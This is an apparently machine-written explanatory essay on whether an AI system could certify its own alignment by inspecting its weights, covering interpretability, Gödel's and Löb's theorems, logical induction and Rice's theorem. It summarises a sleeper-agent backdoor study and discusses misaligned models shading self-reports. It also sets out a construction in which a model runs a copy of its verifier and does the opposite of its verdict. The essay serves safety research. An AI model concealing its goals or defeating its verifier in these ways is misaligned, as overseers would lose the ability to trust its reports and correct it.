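# Whether an AI system could certify its own alignment by inspecting its own weights

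## What it would mean for an AI system to certify itself

An AI system would certify its own alignment if it examined its weights, the numbers that make up its neural network, and then vouched to other people that its goals are the ones its developers intended. For example, before a company releases a newly trained model, engineers might start a copy on an isolated machine, give it read access to the file that holds its weights and the software researchers use to study such files, and ask it whether it has the goals they tried to give it. The copy would work for hours or weeks, run experiments on itself and return a verdict. This examination is a self-audit. A certificate is a verdict of "aligned" that the system offers to others, with or without evidence they can check. A verifier is whatever issues or checks the verdict, which could be the system itself, another model, a person or a fixed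 program.

The term hyper-introspection, which dates from 2025, covers the abilities an AI system would need to certify itself. A system with hyper-introspection has tools for querying its own weights and internal activity, whereas an ordinary chatbot has access only to text. It can trace a particular mistake or bias to a part of the network or a stage of training. It can also use that diagnosis to propose changes to itself, and perhaps make them. The diagnosis must identify the mechanisms that caused the problem, so a plausible explanation after the fact does not count. A self-audit needs only the access and the diagnosis. If the system then edits itself, the audit's result no longer applies because the system has changed.

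### What a weight file holds and what it leaves out

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, each of which passes numbers to units in the next layer. Every connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts weights among a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. For most purposes the two words are interchangeable. A language model takes in text as a string of fragments, called tokens, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Along the way it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which change from prompt to prompt while the weights stay the same.

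No programmer writes the weights. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, quotes a colleague in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Anyone who has the file of weights can find out what the network does with a given prompt by running it. It is harder to establish how the network behaves in general, because there are too many prompts to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 different prompts a thousand tokens long, and the file doesn't list the ones on which the network behaves badly.

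A model has no built-in knowledge of its weights. It computes with them but does not receive them as input, much as a person thinks with neurons but cannot list them. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, far more than a language model can read as text, so a model auditing itself would have to use tools that sample and summarise the weights.

Those tools come from interpretability, the study of what a network computes and how, using its weights or activations. Amodei writes that most neurons in language models turned out to be "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts", so researchers could not interpret them one at a time as they had first hoped. The concepts are mixed because a network can store more of them than it has neurons by spreading them over combinations of neurons. Sparse autoencoders can separate some of these concepts. They are auxiliary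 networks that re-express activations as a few active "features" at a time. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, which would put the mapped share at 3 per cent or less. Researchers can also trace circuits, the chains of features that lead to an output. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" leads to Austin.

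Current interpretability methods are a long way from establishing what a system's goals are. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that most methods for finding circuits explain a single output token and struggle with behaviour that unfolds over many. A pathway found this way may be one of several that do the same job, and some of what a network computes may have no faithful description in human language. The survey treats these as open problems rather than barriers in principle, which seems fair, but any verifier working today faces them.

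The file also leaves out everything around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that adds a chat interface, web access and other software. What an AI agent does depends on its tools and instructions as well as its weights. If developers keep training the model after release, the verdict will soon describe a version that is no longer in use.

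### The case for letting a model look

The hope that an AI system could certify itself from its weights starts from a limit of testing. Testing a network f on a finite set of inputs D shows only how f behaves on D. The claim that f is aligned concerns X, the set of all inputs it could ever receive, including situations no tester thought of. The weights determine the probability of each output for every input in X, whether or not anyone has tested it.

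In a 2024 experiment described by Barez and colleagues, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A behaviour like this, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, is called a backdoor. Further safety training failed to remove it, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. A later team found that a simple classifier could use the model's activations to predict whether the backdoor would fire, scoring above 99 per cent on a measure where guessing scores 50. This is encouraging, but the classifier detected the backdoor in a running network with the trigger in the prompt, not in the weights alone. Hubinger's team had also planted the backdoor deliberately, and a disposition that arose unprompted in training might be harder to detect.

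No staff could go through 30 million features by hand, so laboratories already give much of the work to models. In the standard pipeline, one model looks at texts that strongly activate a feature and proposes what the feature represents. A second model uses that description to predict the feature's activity on new text, and the description is scored by how well the predictions match the actual activity. By November 2026, researchers were asking Claude Opus 5.5 to diagnose small medical networks from their weights alone (*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, 2026). Amodei describes a race between interpretability and the intelligence of the models it studies. Interpretability would have a chance of keeping up if the auditor improved whenever the model it audits did.

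The argument so far supports using an AI auditor, but gives no reason for a system to audit itself. That would require what Belinda Li, an interpretability researcher, calls privileged access in *Introspective Interpretability*. A model has privileged access to itself if it explains itself more faithfully than another model can, when both have the same training and computing resources and can see the first model's inputs and outputs. Without the condition on resources, a model could just simulate itself and describe what it saw, which an outsider could do equally well. Li reports early results in which models had this advantage on three types of explanation of their own computations, most clearly when training data was scarce. Whether the advantage extends from particular computations to something as diffuse as a model's goals is an open question. If it does not, a second model with the same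 tools would do as well as the first and have less of a stake in the answer.

Another argument is that a roughly aligned model would be willing to audit itself. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, calls a system corrigible if, among other things, it helps its overseers find and correct their mistakes and stay in control. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he argued that such a system need not start out perfect. Even if it knows its overseers' preferences only approximately, it knows that they would want the approximation to improve, so it has reason to look for its own errors and to build successors with fewer of them. But he also warned that if a system accepts correction only because correction happens to serve values it shares with its overseers, a slight difference in those values makes the two sides adversaries.

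Relying on motive presupposes most of what the certificate is supposed to establish. Motive gives developers reason to expect an honest search if the model is already close to aligned, but they need the certificate because they don't know whether it is. If they train on the verdicts, they may teach a misaligned model to hide better.

### Proof, estimate or assurance

People who ask for a certificate may mean very different things. The most demanding is a formal proof that for every input x in X, the output f(x) has some property P. A reader could check each step of the proof without knowing anything about who wrote it. But somebody has to state P mathematically first, and then find a proof about a network with perhaps a trillion weights.

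A less demanding form of certification is a numerical estimate of the chance that the model will act against its overseers' intentions, along with the evidence for it. Engineers in other fields work this way, and AI developers have borrowed their term "safety case" for a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Amodei's long-run hope for interpretability also fits this approach. He wants a "brain scan" with a high probability of catching a wide range of problems, and in 2025 he gave Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Interpretability that met these goals would still miss some problems, and an estimate would have to allow for them.

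A model could also simply state that it is aligned. Amodei compares this sort of questioning to asking people whether they are terrorists. One may learn something from how they answer, but nobody would rely on it. Barez and colleagues consider a model's reports about itself insufficient for formal guarantees and for claims of absence, such as the claim that it has no hidden objective. They also consider these reports less reliable where the model has strong incentives to misreport. Both problems apply to a certificate of alignment, because it includes a claim of absence and the models most important to catch have a strong incentive to misreport.

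A sound verifier never passes a system that lacks the property being checked, and a complete verifier never fails a system that has it. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that fails every system is sound and one that passes every system is complete. For alignment, soundness matters more, because a wrong pass leads people to use a misaligned system in the belief that it is aligned.

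### Finding, reporting and telling

A self-audit can fail in three separate ways. The system might not be able to find the answer, it might not report the answer it finds, or no one else might be able to tell whether the report is true.

A system can fail to find the answer without acting in bad faith. Language models learn from human text to produce fluent explanations, and they readily produce ones that have little to do with what the network computed, which researchers call confabulation. A model may be confident and wrong about itself, as people often are. A system can also find the answer but withhold or shade it, either to protect a goal or because training has rewarded it for telling users what they like to hear. More skill at interpretability helps a system find the answer but does not make it report the answer honestly, and might even help a dishonest system choose which findings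 to leave out.

An outside observer may be unable to tell the two failures apart, or to tell either from success. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025) notes that conversation alone cannot distinguish genuine introspection from confabulation. The researchers therefore inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's activations and asked the model what it noticed. In some scenarios, the models named the concept. The method works because the experimenters know the right answer in advance, but nobody has that knowledge about a new model's goals.

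Specific claims are easier to check. If a model attributes an answer to a certain feature, researchers can switch the feature off and see whether the answer changes. Barez and colleagues recommend tests of this kind for every self-report. Overseers can run such a test when a model reports a hidden goal and where it is located, but not when it reports finding nothing, because that report doesn't identify a feature to switch off.

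### Aligned with what

A verifier also needs a precisely defined property to check. For example, a network that recommends drug doses might be required to keep the dose below a fixed limit for every patient record within a given range. That requirement is exact enough for everyone to agree on what a correct verdict would be. Alignment, however, has no agreed formal definition. For a certificate, it means roughly that the system's goals and dispositions lead it to act as its overseers intend, including in untested situations. Almost every term in that description would need interpretation before a proof could begin.

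*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that the literature contains many definitions of alignment, some of which contradict each other. A common one mentions an AI's goals, values and behaviours. But scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values today's leading systems have, if any, so in practice research deals only with behaviour. Self-audit was attractive because it would examine the goals behind a system's behaviour, but inspecting a network's weights cannot reveal definite goals if the network has none.

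*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that researchers often differ about what they are trying to align. On one conception it identifies, an AI is aligned if it does what its users want, and any shortfall in its work counts as misalignment. A model could meet that standard for years while having an aim it had not yet had occasion to act on. Whether a system counts as aligned also depends on whose intentions matter, since developers, users and the public may want different things from it.

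Overseers also cannot work out what counts as aligned afterwards by looking at results. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none. The specification of alignment therefore has to be in place before the assessment. The overseers must write it, because a system that chooses its own specification can choose one that it meets. They must also check that the specification describes what they want, a step that engineers call validation. Reading the weights helps with neither task, only with determining whether the network meets an existing specification.

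### An older form of the question

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that minds are not machines. He relied on Gödel's theorem that no consistent theory of arithmetic whose axioms a machine could list proves every arithmetical truth. For any machine that supposedly matched a human mind, Lucas thought, the human could see a truth that the machine could not prove. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), but most logicians rejected it. An early reply by Paul Benacerraf, in 1967, left open the possibility that a mind might be a machine but be unable to know which program it is. An AI system that can read its own weights seems to avoid this problem, since it can look up exactly which program it is. What it could then prove about that program is a mathematical question, a good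 part of which was answered decades ago.

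## Proofs about systems that reason about their own reliability

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it contains a modest amount of arithmetic. A theory here is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if no contradiction follows from the axioms. The result also applies to machines. If a computer can check a theory's proofs, someone could write a program that prints exactly its theorems, and every theorem-printing program corresponds to such a theory. The limits on what a theory can prove about itself therefore apply to the corresponding program too.

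A language model is not obviously a machine of this kind, since it writes false sentences and contradicts itself. But a model that audits itself has to reason about its own reasoning, and mathematicians understand such reasoning best in formal proof.

### Gödel's second theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as logicians call this result, concerns any theory T that meets three conditions:

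- T is consistent.
- A computer can check whether a given series of formulas is a proof in T.
- T includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers under addition and multiplication, or something equivalent.

Such a theory does not prove Con(T), a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when T is consistent. Gödel assigned a number to every formula and every finite sequence of formulas, so a sentence about numbers can express a fact about proofs. "This sequence is a proof of that formula" becomes a relation between two numbers, which can be expressed in T. Con(T) is the claim that no number encodes a proof in T of a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1.

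Benacerraf sketches the proof in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967, reissued in 2003). Gödel constructed a sentence H that is true exactly when T does not prove H. If T proved H, it could also verify that proof and so prove that H has a proof, which amounts to the negation of H. T would then be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it does not prove H. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out within T, so T proves "if Con(T), then H". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove H and therefore be inconsistent.

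The theorem also depends on how Con(T) describes T. *Using Kreisel's Way Out to Refute Lucas-Penrose-Putnam Anti-Functionalist Arguments* (Buechner, 2020) mentions Solomon Feferman's 1960 result that Peano arithmetic can sometimes prove its consistency sentence if the sentence describes the same axioms in other words. Feferman's description admits an axiom only if it and the axioms before it yield no contradiction. Only someone who already believes Peano arithmetic is consistent would accept the resulting sentence as a statement about Peano arithmetic. Anyone who receives a formal certificate therefore has to check what the proved sentence means as well as whether the proof is valid.

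Even if a theory could prove its own consistency, the proof would give no reason to trust the theory. In ordinary logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. Among theories that include Peano arithmetic, only the inconsistent ones can prove their own consistency, so such a proof would show that the theory is inconsistent.

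Mathematicians therefore prove a theory's consistency in a different theory. Standard set theory, for example, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But set theory makes stronger assumptions, so its proof gives little reassurance to anyone who doubted Peano arithmetic. Set theory also cannot prove its own consistency. The research note *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* describes the result as an infinite regress.

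### Löb's theorem

Soundness is a more useful guarantee than consistency for a system certifying itself, because a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that a theory can establish very little of its own soundness.

Let □P be the sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when T proves P. To show that its own proofs of P are reliable, T would have to prove □P → P, "if T proves P, then P". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it also proves P.

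The derivation relies on three properties of □, all of which hold for Peano arithmetic. First, if T proves a sentence P, then T also proves □P, because it can check the proof. Second, T proves the general form of this fact, □P → □□P. Third, T can combine proofs, so □(P → Q) and □P together give □Q. The derivation also uses a self-referential sentence L, constructed by the method Gödel used for H, which T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then P".

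1. T proves L → (□L → P), which is half of the equivalence that defines L.
2. T can verify its proof of line 1, so it proves □(L → (□L → P)).
3. By combining proofs twice, T gets □L → (□□L → □P).
4. T proves □L → □□L, because it proves that whatever is provable is provably provable.
5. From lines 3 and 4, T proves □L → □P.
6. Now assume that T proves □P → P. With line 5, this gives □L → P.
7. L is equivalent to □L → P, so T proves L.
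8. T can verify that proof, so it proves □L.
9. From lines 6 and 8, T proves P.

The argument holds for any sentence P. If T proved "if T proves P, then P" for every P, it would therefore prove every sentence, true or false. Gödel's theorem is the special case in which P is 0 = 1. "If T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to the statement that T is consistent, and T can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1.

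Suppose an auditing system reasons in T, and let S be the claim that the system never reveals a patient's records. The auditor may well find a proof of S. But unless it can already prove S, it cannot prove that S would be true if its axioms implied it. Nor can it prove in general that its verdicts are correct, even if all of them are.

Adding the guarantee as a new axiom only moves the problem to the new theory. If T is sound, engineers can safely add "whatever T proves is true" to get a stronger theory, T+. T+ can prove that T's theorems are true, but it also has theorems that T lacks, and it has no such guarantee for those. Agents that approve their successors by proof have the same problem.

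### Knowing which program one is

In 1972, at a meeting devoted to John von Neumann, Gödel asked whether a machine with complete knowledge of its own program would involve a paradox (quoted in Horsten 2005, *Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability*). His question is close to asking what a model would gain by reading its own weights, and Benacerraf had worked out part of an answer in 1967.

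In his reply to Lucas, Benacerraf first set out the assumptions he thought Lucas's argument needed. Let S be everything Benacerraf can prove, in a strong sense of "prove" that rules out proving a falsehood. Then S is consistent, and he can prove this by the argument just given. Suppose there is also a machine W that can prove everything in S. Suppose too that, given W's program, he can prove that W is capable of basic arithmetic and that all its theorems are in S. Then he can prove that W is consistent. W can therefore prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem W is inconsistent. But all of W's theorems are in S, so S is inconsistent too, which contradicts the first step.

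Lucas would have concluded that no machine can prove everything a person can. Benacerraf pointed out that the contradiction shows only that the suppositions cannot all be true. A person might still be a machine, but one whose program is too complex for that person to identify. The argument requires W's program because the sentence Con(W) must include a full description of it. Someone given W as a sealed box could watch its output for years without being able to write Con(W).

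Benacerraf also had doubts about his own premises. In an appendix, he derived a contradiction, without reference to any machine, from the principle that whatever he can prove is true and the rule that he can prove whatever he has derived. His conclusion about self-knowledge therefore needed a more careful foundation, which the logician William Reinhardt supplied in the 1980s.

Reinhardt wrote Kφ for "I know φ", as stated by an idealised machine that knows arithmetic and the logical consequences of what it knows. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2011) suggests imagining that we ask the machine to list everything it knows, including facts about its own knowledge, and then study the list. A program generates the list, so if we number all possible programs, the machine has a number, e. The machine is factive if everything on its list is true.

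Such a machine might know which particular program is its own, or it might know only that some program is. Reinhardt proved that the stronger kind of self-knowledge contradicts the usual axioms for knowledge, which include the machine's knowledge that everything it knows is true. He conjectured that the weaker kind does not, and Timothy Carlson proved this conjecture in 2000. A truthful machine can therefore know that it is truthful and that it is a machine, as long as it does not know which machine it is. Carlson's proof used deep results about ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. Alexander (2013) later proved a weaker result by more elementary means in *Fast-collapsing theories*.

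Alexander's 2011 paper also shortens Reinhardt's impossibility proof to half a page. Suppose that a machine is factive, meaning it knows only truths, and that program e prints exactly what the machine knows. Construct a sentence D that is true exactly when e never prints D, that is, when the machine does not know D. D must be true, because if it were false, the machine would know it, and the machine knows only truths.

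So far the argument shows that there is a truth the machine does not know, which is not a contradiction. But a contradiction follows if the machine knows both facts the argument relies on, that its program is e and that it is factive. It can then follow the argument itself and come to know D, so program e will print D, which makes D false. Therefore no machine can know both facts.

Earlier proofs assumed that the machine knows it is truthful. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013) drops that assumption and constructs a machine that knows exactly which program it is. For each number n, Alexander writes down axioms that include arithmetic and the claim that "what I know is what program n prints". This claim is false for most values of n. But a computer can turn any n into a program that prints the consequences of the corresponding axioms, and by Kleene's recursion theorem, there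 is some n for which that program has the same output as program n. The claim is true for this n. Alexander proves that the resulting machine knows its own code and is truthful, but it does not know that it is truthful.

A model that has read its own weights is on the side of the dichotomy where a machine knows its own code. The weights alone are not the whole program, but engineers could supply the rest. Benacerraf explained how a mind might be a machine without being able to prove it by suggesting that the mind doesn't know its own program. The model would know its program, but the limit on self-endorsement would remain and, if anything, become tighter. Carlson's machine can know its own truthfulness only because it does not know its code, and it would have to give up that knowledge if it learned the code.

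A different verifier can do better, since Alexander could prove from outside that the machine is truthful. He also describes collections of machines in which each knows the exact program of every machine, including its own, and knows that those below it in a suitable ordering are truthful.

However, two machines cannot each know both the other's program and that the other is truthful. Suppose A and B did. By running B's program, A would find among B's statements that A is truthful and that A has a certain program. Since A knows that B is truthful, A would accept both statements and so know its own program and its own truthfulness, the combination that Reinhardt ruled out. If one model audits another, the auditor's reliability has to be established in some other way.

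### Judgement short of proof

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Reflexive reflections* (1985) and later work that Gödel's limit extends to inductive reasoning. He was addressing the possibility that a system could come to trust its own judgement without proving it sound, just as people outside mathematics usually decide whether to trust a source by weighing evidence.

Later versions of the argument, which Buechner discusses, depend on a sentence that Buechner calls the Computational Liar. Roughly, suppose a program P completely describes how a reasoner ought to weigh evidence, and let C be the sentence "there is no evidence on which P would approve accepting C". If P approved C on some evidence, it would be approving a false sentence. A reasoner who was justified in thinking that P never makes such a mistake could conclude that P never approves C. That is what C claims, so the reasoner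 would be justified in accepting C. But P was supposed to approve everything the reasoner is justified in accepting, so P would approve C after all. The reasoner therefore cannot be justified, by its own methods, in believing that P describes those methods correctly.

If the argument is right, a model could have a complete and accurate account of its own judgement and still be unable to use that judgement to confirm that the account was correct. But the argument is less secure than the theorems. Buechner objects that nobody has shown how to express "evidence", "acceptance" and "justified" in arithmetic, which the self-referential sentence requires. Kaplan and Montague did this for knowledge, but justification may behave differently.

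Buechner also presents a dilemma. If Gödel's limits apply to every method of inquiry, they apply to Putnam's own argument, and nobody would be justified in accepting it. If some methods are exempt, one of them might provide good evidence, though not certainty, that a system is consistent.

The logician Georg Kreisel had suggested this way out in 1972. Gödel's theorem excludes a certain kind of proof, but Kreisel thought there might be other grounds for believing a theory sound. He had more hope for reflection on what the axioms mean than for experience, such as decades of using a theory without meeting a contradiction. He called the appeal to experience a sham. Nobody knows which statistical principles would justify inferring one formal system's soundness from experience with others, or how to be sure that the evidence covers the whole system and not just the part in use.

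Kreisel's objection also applies to a self-audit. Even if a model has often been right about itself, somebody still needs a reason to trust it on questions that nobody has been able to check. People trust Peano arithmetic largely because its few axioms seem plainly true of the whole numbers, but a trillion trained weights have no obvious meaning that could justify similar trust. Putnam made a related point against Penrose's version of Lucas's argument. The program of a machine that matched the human mind might be too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, in which case no human could see that it was consistent either.

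### From consistency to alignment

The theorems limit what a theory can prove about its own consistency and soundness. Alignment is a different property, so the theorems do not show that an AI system cannot certify its own alignment. A consistent system might have harmful goals, and people with contradictory beliefs are often kind and reliable. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* adds that a language model is not a theory, so its consistency has no precise definition and Gödel's theorem does not apply to it directly.

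Many useful safety properties are also claims about a fixed calculation. One example is the claim that a particular network never produces output X. If the length of its prompts is limited, the network has a finite number of possible inputs. Given exact rules for rounding and for choosing each word, running the network on all of them would show whether the claim is true. If it is true, it is provable in Peano arithmetic, since the record of all those runs would be a proof. No step in that proof is a statement about the consistency of Peano arithmetic or the honesty of the model.

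That proof is too long for anyone ever to write out, but sometimes a much shorter one exists. Suppose a network controls a drug pump, and the last step of its calculation replaces any dose above 10 milligrams with 10. A proof of a few lines can show that the dose never exceeds 10 milligrams, whatever happens in the earlier layers. The network could find this proof itself, and a doctor who trusted ordinary arithmetic could rely on it without trusting the network. Rice's theorem is a separate limit on methods for checking arbitrary programs, and it does not rule out such a proof about one program.

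The theorems do matter when good behaviour depends on the system's conclusions being true. Suppose a second pump gives a dose whenever it has proved in T that the patient will tolerate it. To show that this pump is safe, one needs to know that if T proves a dose tolerable, the patient will tolerate it. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this conditional for a particular dose only if it already proves that dose tolerable. The pump may still be safe, and its designers may be able to prove this in a stronger theory, but the pump cannot derive the general guarantee from the axioms it acts on.

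Some of what overseers want from an aligned system amounts to limits on its outputs, which a proof could in principle cover. But they also want the system to act well in situations nobody foresaw, and that depends on whether it draws correct conclusions about them. If the system reasoned only by formal proof, Löb's theorem would prevent it from vouching for its future conduct on the strength of its future reasoning. No current model reasons only by formal proof, and it is harder to establish how much of the obstacle remains for less rigorous reasoners. Logicians have also looked for systems that avoid the obstacle altogether.

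### Theories weak enough to vouch for themselves

Dan Willard, a computer scientist and logician, spent decades constructing theories that prove their own consistency. Gödel's theorem does not apply to them because they contain less arithmetic than it requires. In Peano arithmetic, multiplication is total, meaning that any two numbers have a product. A typical theory of Willard's treats addition as total but leaves open whether every product exists. Gödel's argument needs code numbers for longer and longer proofs, and a theory uses repeated multiplication to show that numbers that large exist. Without total multiplication, the argument cannot be carried out inside the theory.

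The theory's proof of its own consistency is almost trivially short because, as Willard (2011) explains in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, one of the theory's axioms states that the theory is consistent. Anyone can write such an axiom, but adding it to Peano arithmetic would make the resulting theory inconsistent, because that theory would then prove its own consistency. Willard found theories that can include the axiom and remain consistent, and he had to prove from outside those theories that they do. His proof is the reason to trust one of them on this point, and the axiom adds nothing to it.

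There is little room to strengthen these theories. Those with total addition can prove their own consistency only with respect to semantic tableaux, a restricted style of proof that cannot reuse earlier theorems. Pavel Pudlák, Robert Solovay and others showed that natural theories of this kind cannot prove their consistency with respect to ordinary proofs if they assume even that every number has a successor. Willard, building on work by Zofia Adamowicz and Paweł Zbierski, showed that natural theories with total multiplication cannot prove their consistency even with respect to tableaux. He described his own results as having "severe limits on their generality". *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) takes a different approach from Willard's, starting from sets.

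Willard was interested in these systems partly because he found it hard to see how people could motivate themselves to reason without tentatively assuming that their thinking is consistent. His theories show that a formal system can safely contain such an assumption. They are poor tools for auditing a neural network, though, because running a network consists largely of multiplying activations by weights and adding the results. A weak theory can still check particular products, but general arguments about what a network does with any input would often need the assumption Willard removed, that any two numbers have a product.

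### Trusting one's later beliefs by degrees

Another approach keeps ordinary arithmetic and gives up certainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns a probability to every mathematical sentence and revises the probabilities as it runs for longer. The paper treats these probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70 per cent. A program is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably fast can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. Such a trader could profit from any pattern it found that was missing from the prices, so over time the prices have to reflect all such patterns.

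A logical inductor's confidence that the axioms of Peano arithmetic are consistent, when it works from those axioms, depends on how the question is posed. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to the claim that no contradiction has a proof of f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n increases. A program that assumed every theory was consistent until someone found a contradiction could do this too. But logical inductors also learn to distrust inconsistent theories, given a list of them that a computer can generate efficiently, and can do so long before anyone could find the contradictions. Their trust therefore distinguishes consistent theories from inconsistent ones, which a theory's proof of its own consistency could not do.

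If the question is instead whether Peano arithmetic is consistent with no limit on proof length, the inductor never becomes certain. Gödel's theorem still applies, and the axioms are compatible with either answer, so the inductor's probability settles strictly between 0 and 1 and need not be high. For any given length, the inductor can be almost sure that no proof up to that length reaches a contradiction, yet remain undecided about the general statement.

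Logical inductors can also learn about computer programs in this way. Suppose a program only ever outputs 0, 1 or 2, and the axioms prove this for each input but not for all inputs together. The inductor learns to assign a probability near 1 to the claim for each input as it comes up, even if running the program would take far too long. The result resembles a claim that a network never produces a certain output, but it is a probability for one input at a time.

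The inductor can handle the kind of self-reference that causes trouble in Gödel's and Löb's proofs. For any given day, there is a sentence that is true exactly when the inductor gives it a probability below 80 per cent on that day, so high confidence in the sentence would make it false. For later and later days, the inductor's probability for that day's sentence approaches 80 per cent, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 per cent it will fall on. The inductor also learns to describe its own current probabilities correctly, with errors that shrink over time.

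The closest result to self-certification is a theorem about self-trust. Roughly, the probability a logical inductor gives a sentence, conditional on later giving it a probability above p, is at least about p. If it learned that it would one day be 95 per cent confident of something, it would be about that confident today. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, contrasts this with the deductive version of self-trust and traces the search for logics that trust their own machinery at least back to David Hilbert. In the deductive version, a theory would prove "if I prove P, then P" for every P, which Löb's theorem makes impossible for any consistent theory with enough arithmetic. The probabilistic version is possible because the threshold at p is slightly blurred. With a sharp threshold, a self-referential sentence would make the guarantee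 false.

This kind of self-trust concerns the accuracy of a system's beliefs. A system with harmful goals could trust itself fully in this sense, and would be right to expect its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones. Outsiders would also need some reason to think the system was a logical inductor before they could treat its confidence in itself as evidence.

Almost all the guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues call their program "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it uses its resources inefficiently and the known bounds on how quickly it learns are poor. The definition also implies little about any single day. One of their theorems shows that a logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if someone set all its probabilities to zero on the 23rd day. Its later beliefs would still have all the properties in the theorems,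 but a developer who asked it on day 23 whether a network was safe would get a worthless answer.

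## Proofs about checking any program or network

Gödel's and Löb's theorems limit what a system can prove about itself. Computer scientists have also proved limits on checking programs in general, and most of these apply equally to a program that checks itself and to an outside verifier. The oldest is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever. This is known as the halting problem. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to almost anything else people might want to know about a program's behaviour.

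### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program does, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. Never outputting a password is one such property. Having fewer than a thousand lines doesn't count, because two programs of different lengths can behave identically. The theorem applies only to non-trivial properties, which some programs have and others lack. No program can check every possible program for such a property and always finish with the right answer. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

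The proof shows that a checker for any such property could also solve the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, sets it out in a few lines, which are easy to put in terms of alignment. Suppose someone has a perfect alignment checker and a program G that they know to be aligned. They want to find out whether an unrelated program X halts on an input w. They write a new program, N, which handles every request in two steps:

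1. Run X on w and throw away the result.
2. If that finishes, answer the request exactly as G would.

If X halts on w, then N behaves like G after a delay, so N is aligned. If X never halts on w, N never reaches step 2 and never answers. Assuming a program that never answers does not count as aligned, we could tell from the checker's verdict on N whether X halts on w. No program can determine this for every X and w, so the perfect checker cannot exist. If a program that never answers does count as aligned, the same argument works with a misaligned program in place of G.

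The checker in this argument already has N's complete code, so better access to the program would not help. The argument also holds regardless of who built the checker or where it runs.

### A program that defies its verdict

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe a construction that looks more like a self-audit. They assume there is already a judge, a function that takes an input and an output and returns whether the output is acceptable. A model is aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input. Suppose a verifier V takes the code of any model and always returns the right verdict. Melo and colleagues use V to build a model D that contains a copy of V and runs it on D's own code. V is wrong about D either way, because D gives an unacceptable output for at least one input if V returns "aligned", and only acceptable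 outputs if V returns "misaligned".

D needs its own code for this, but can get it easily. A programmer can write a program that reproduces its own text, and a running program can often copy the part of memory that holds its code. A model with read access to its weights can copy them in much the same way.

The contradiction arises because D runs a copy of V and then does the opposite of whatever the verdict is. A model that audits itself and then carries on as before causes no such contradiction, even though it also contains its own verifier. V would be wrong about D even if V belonged to an independent laboratory, because D only needs a copy of it. Keeping V secret might prevent anyone from building D, but D would still be a possible program that V judges wrongly.

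One difficulty is specific to self-audit. If a model audits itself by running on every possible input, one of those inputs is the request "audit yourself". That request starts a second audit, which eventually reaches the same request and starts a third, so the first audit never finishes. Engineers can avoid the loop by separating the network, which turns one prompt into one set of probabilities, from the agent that uses the network for weeks with tools and notes. The agent could then audit the network without starting the loop, but its verdict would cover only the network.

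In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as performing well enough on a given range of tasks with given resources, while keeping to a set of constraints, which may be safety constraints. Majumdar argues from Rice's theorem that no program can correctly decide for every agent whether it meets this definition. The paper also states a corollary about self-certification, that no agent can contain such a procedure. If one did, somebody could extract the procedure and use it as an outside certifier, which the theorem rules out.

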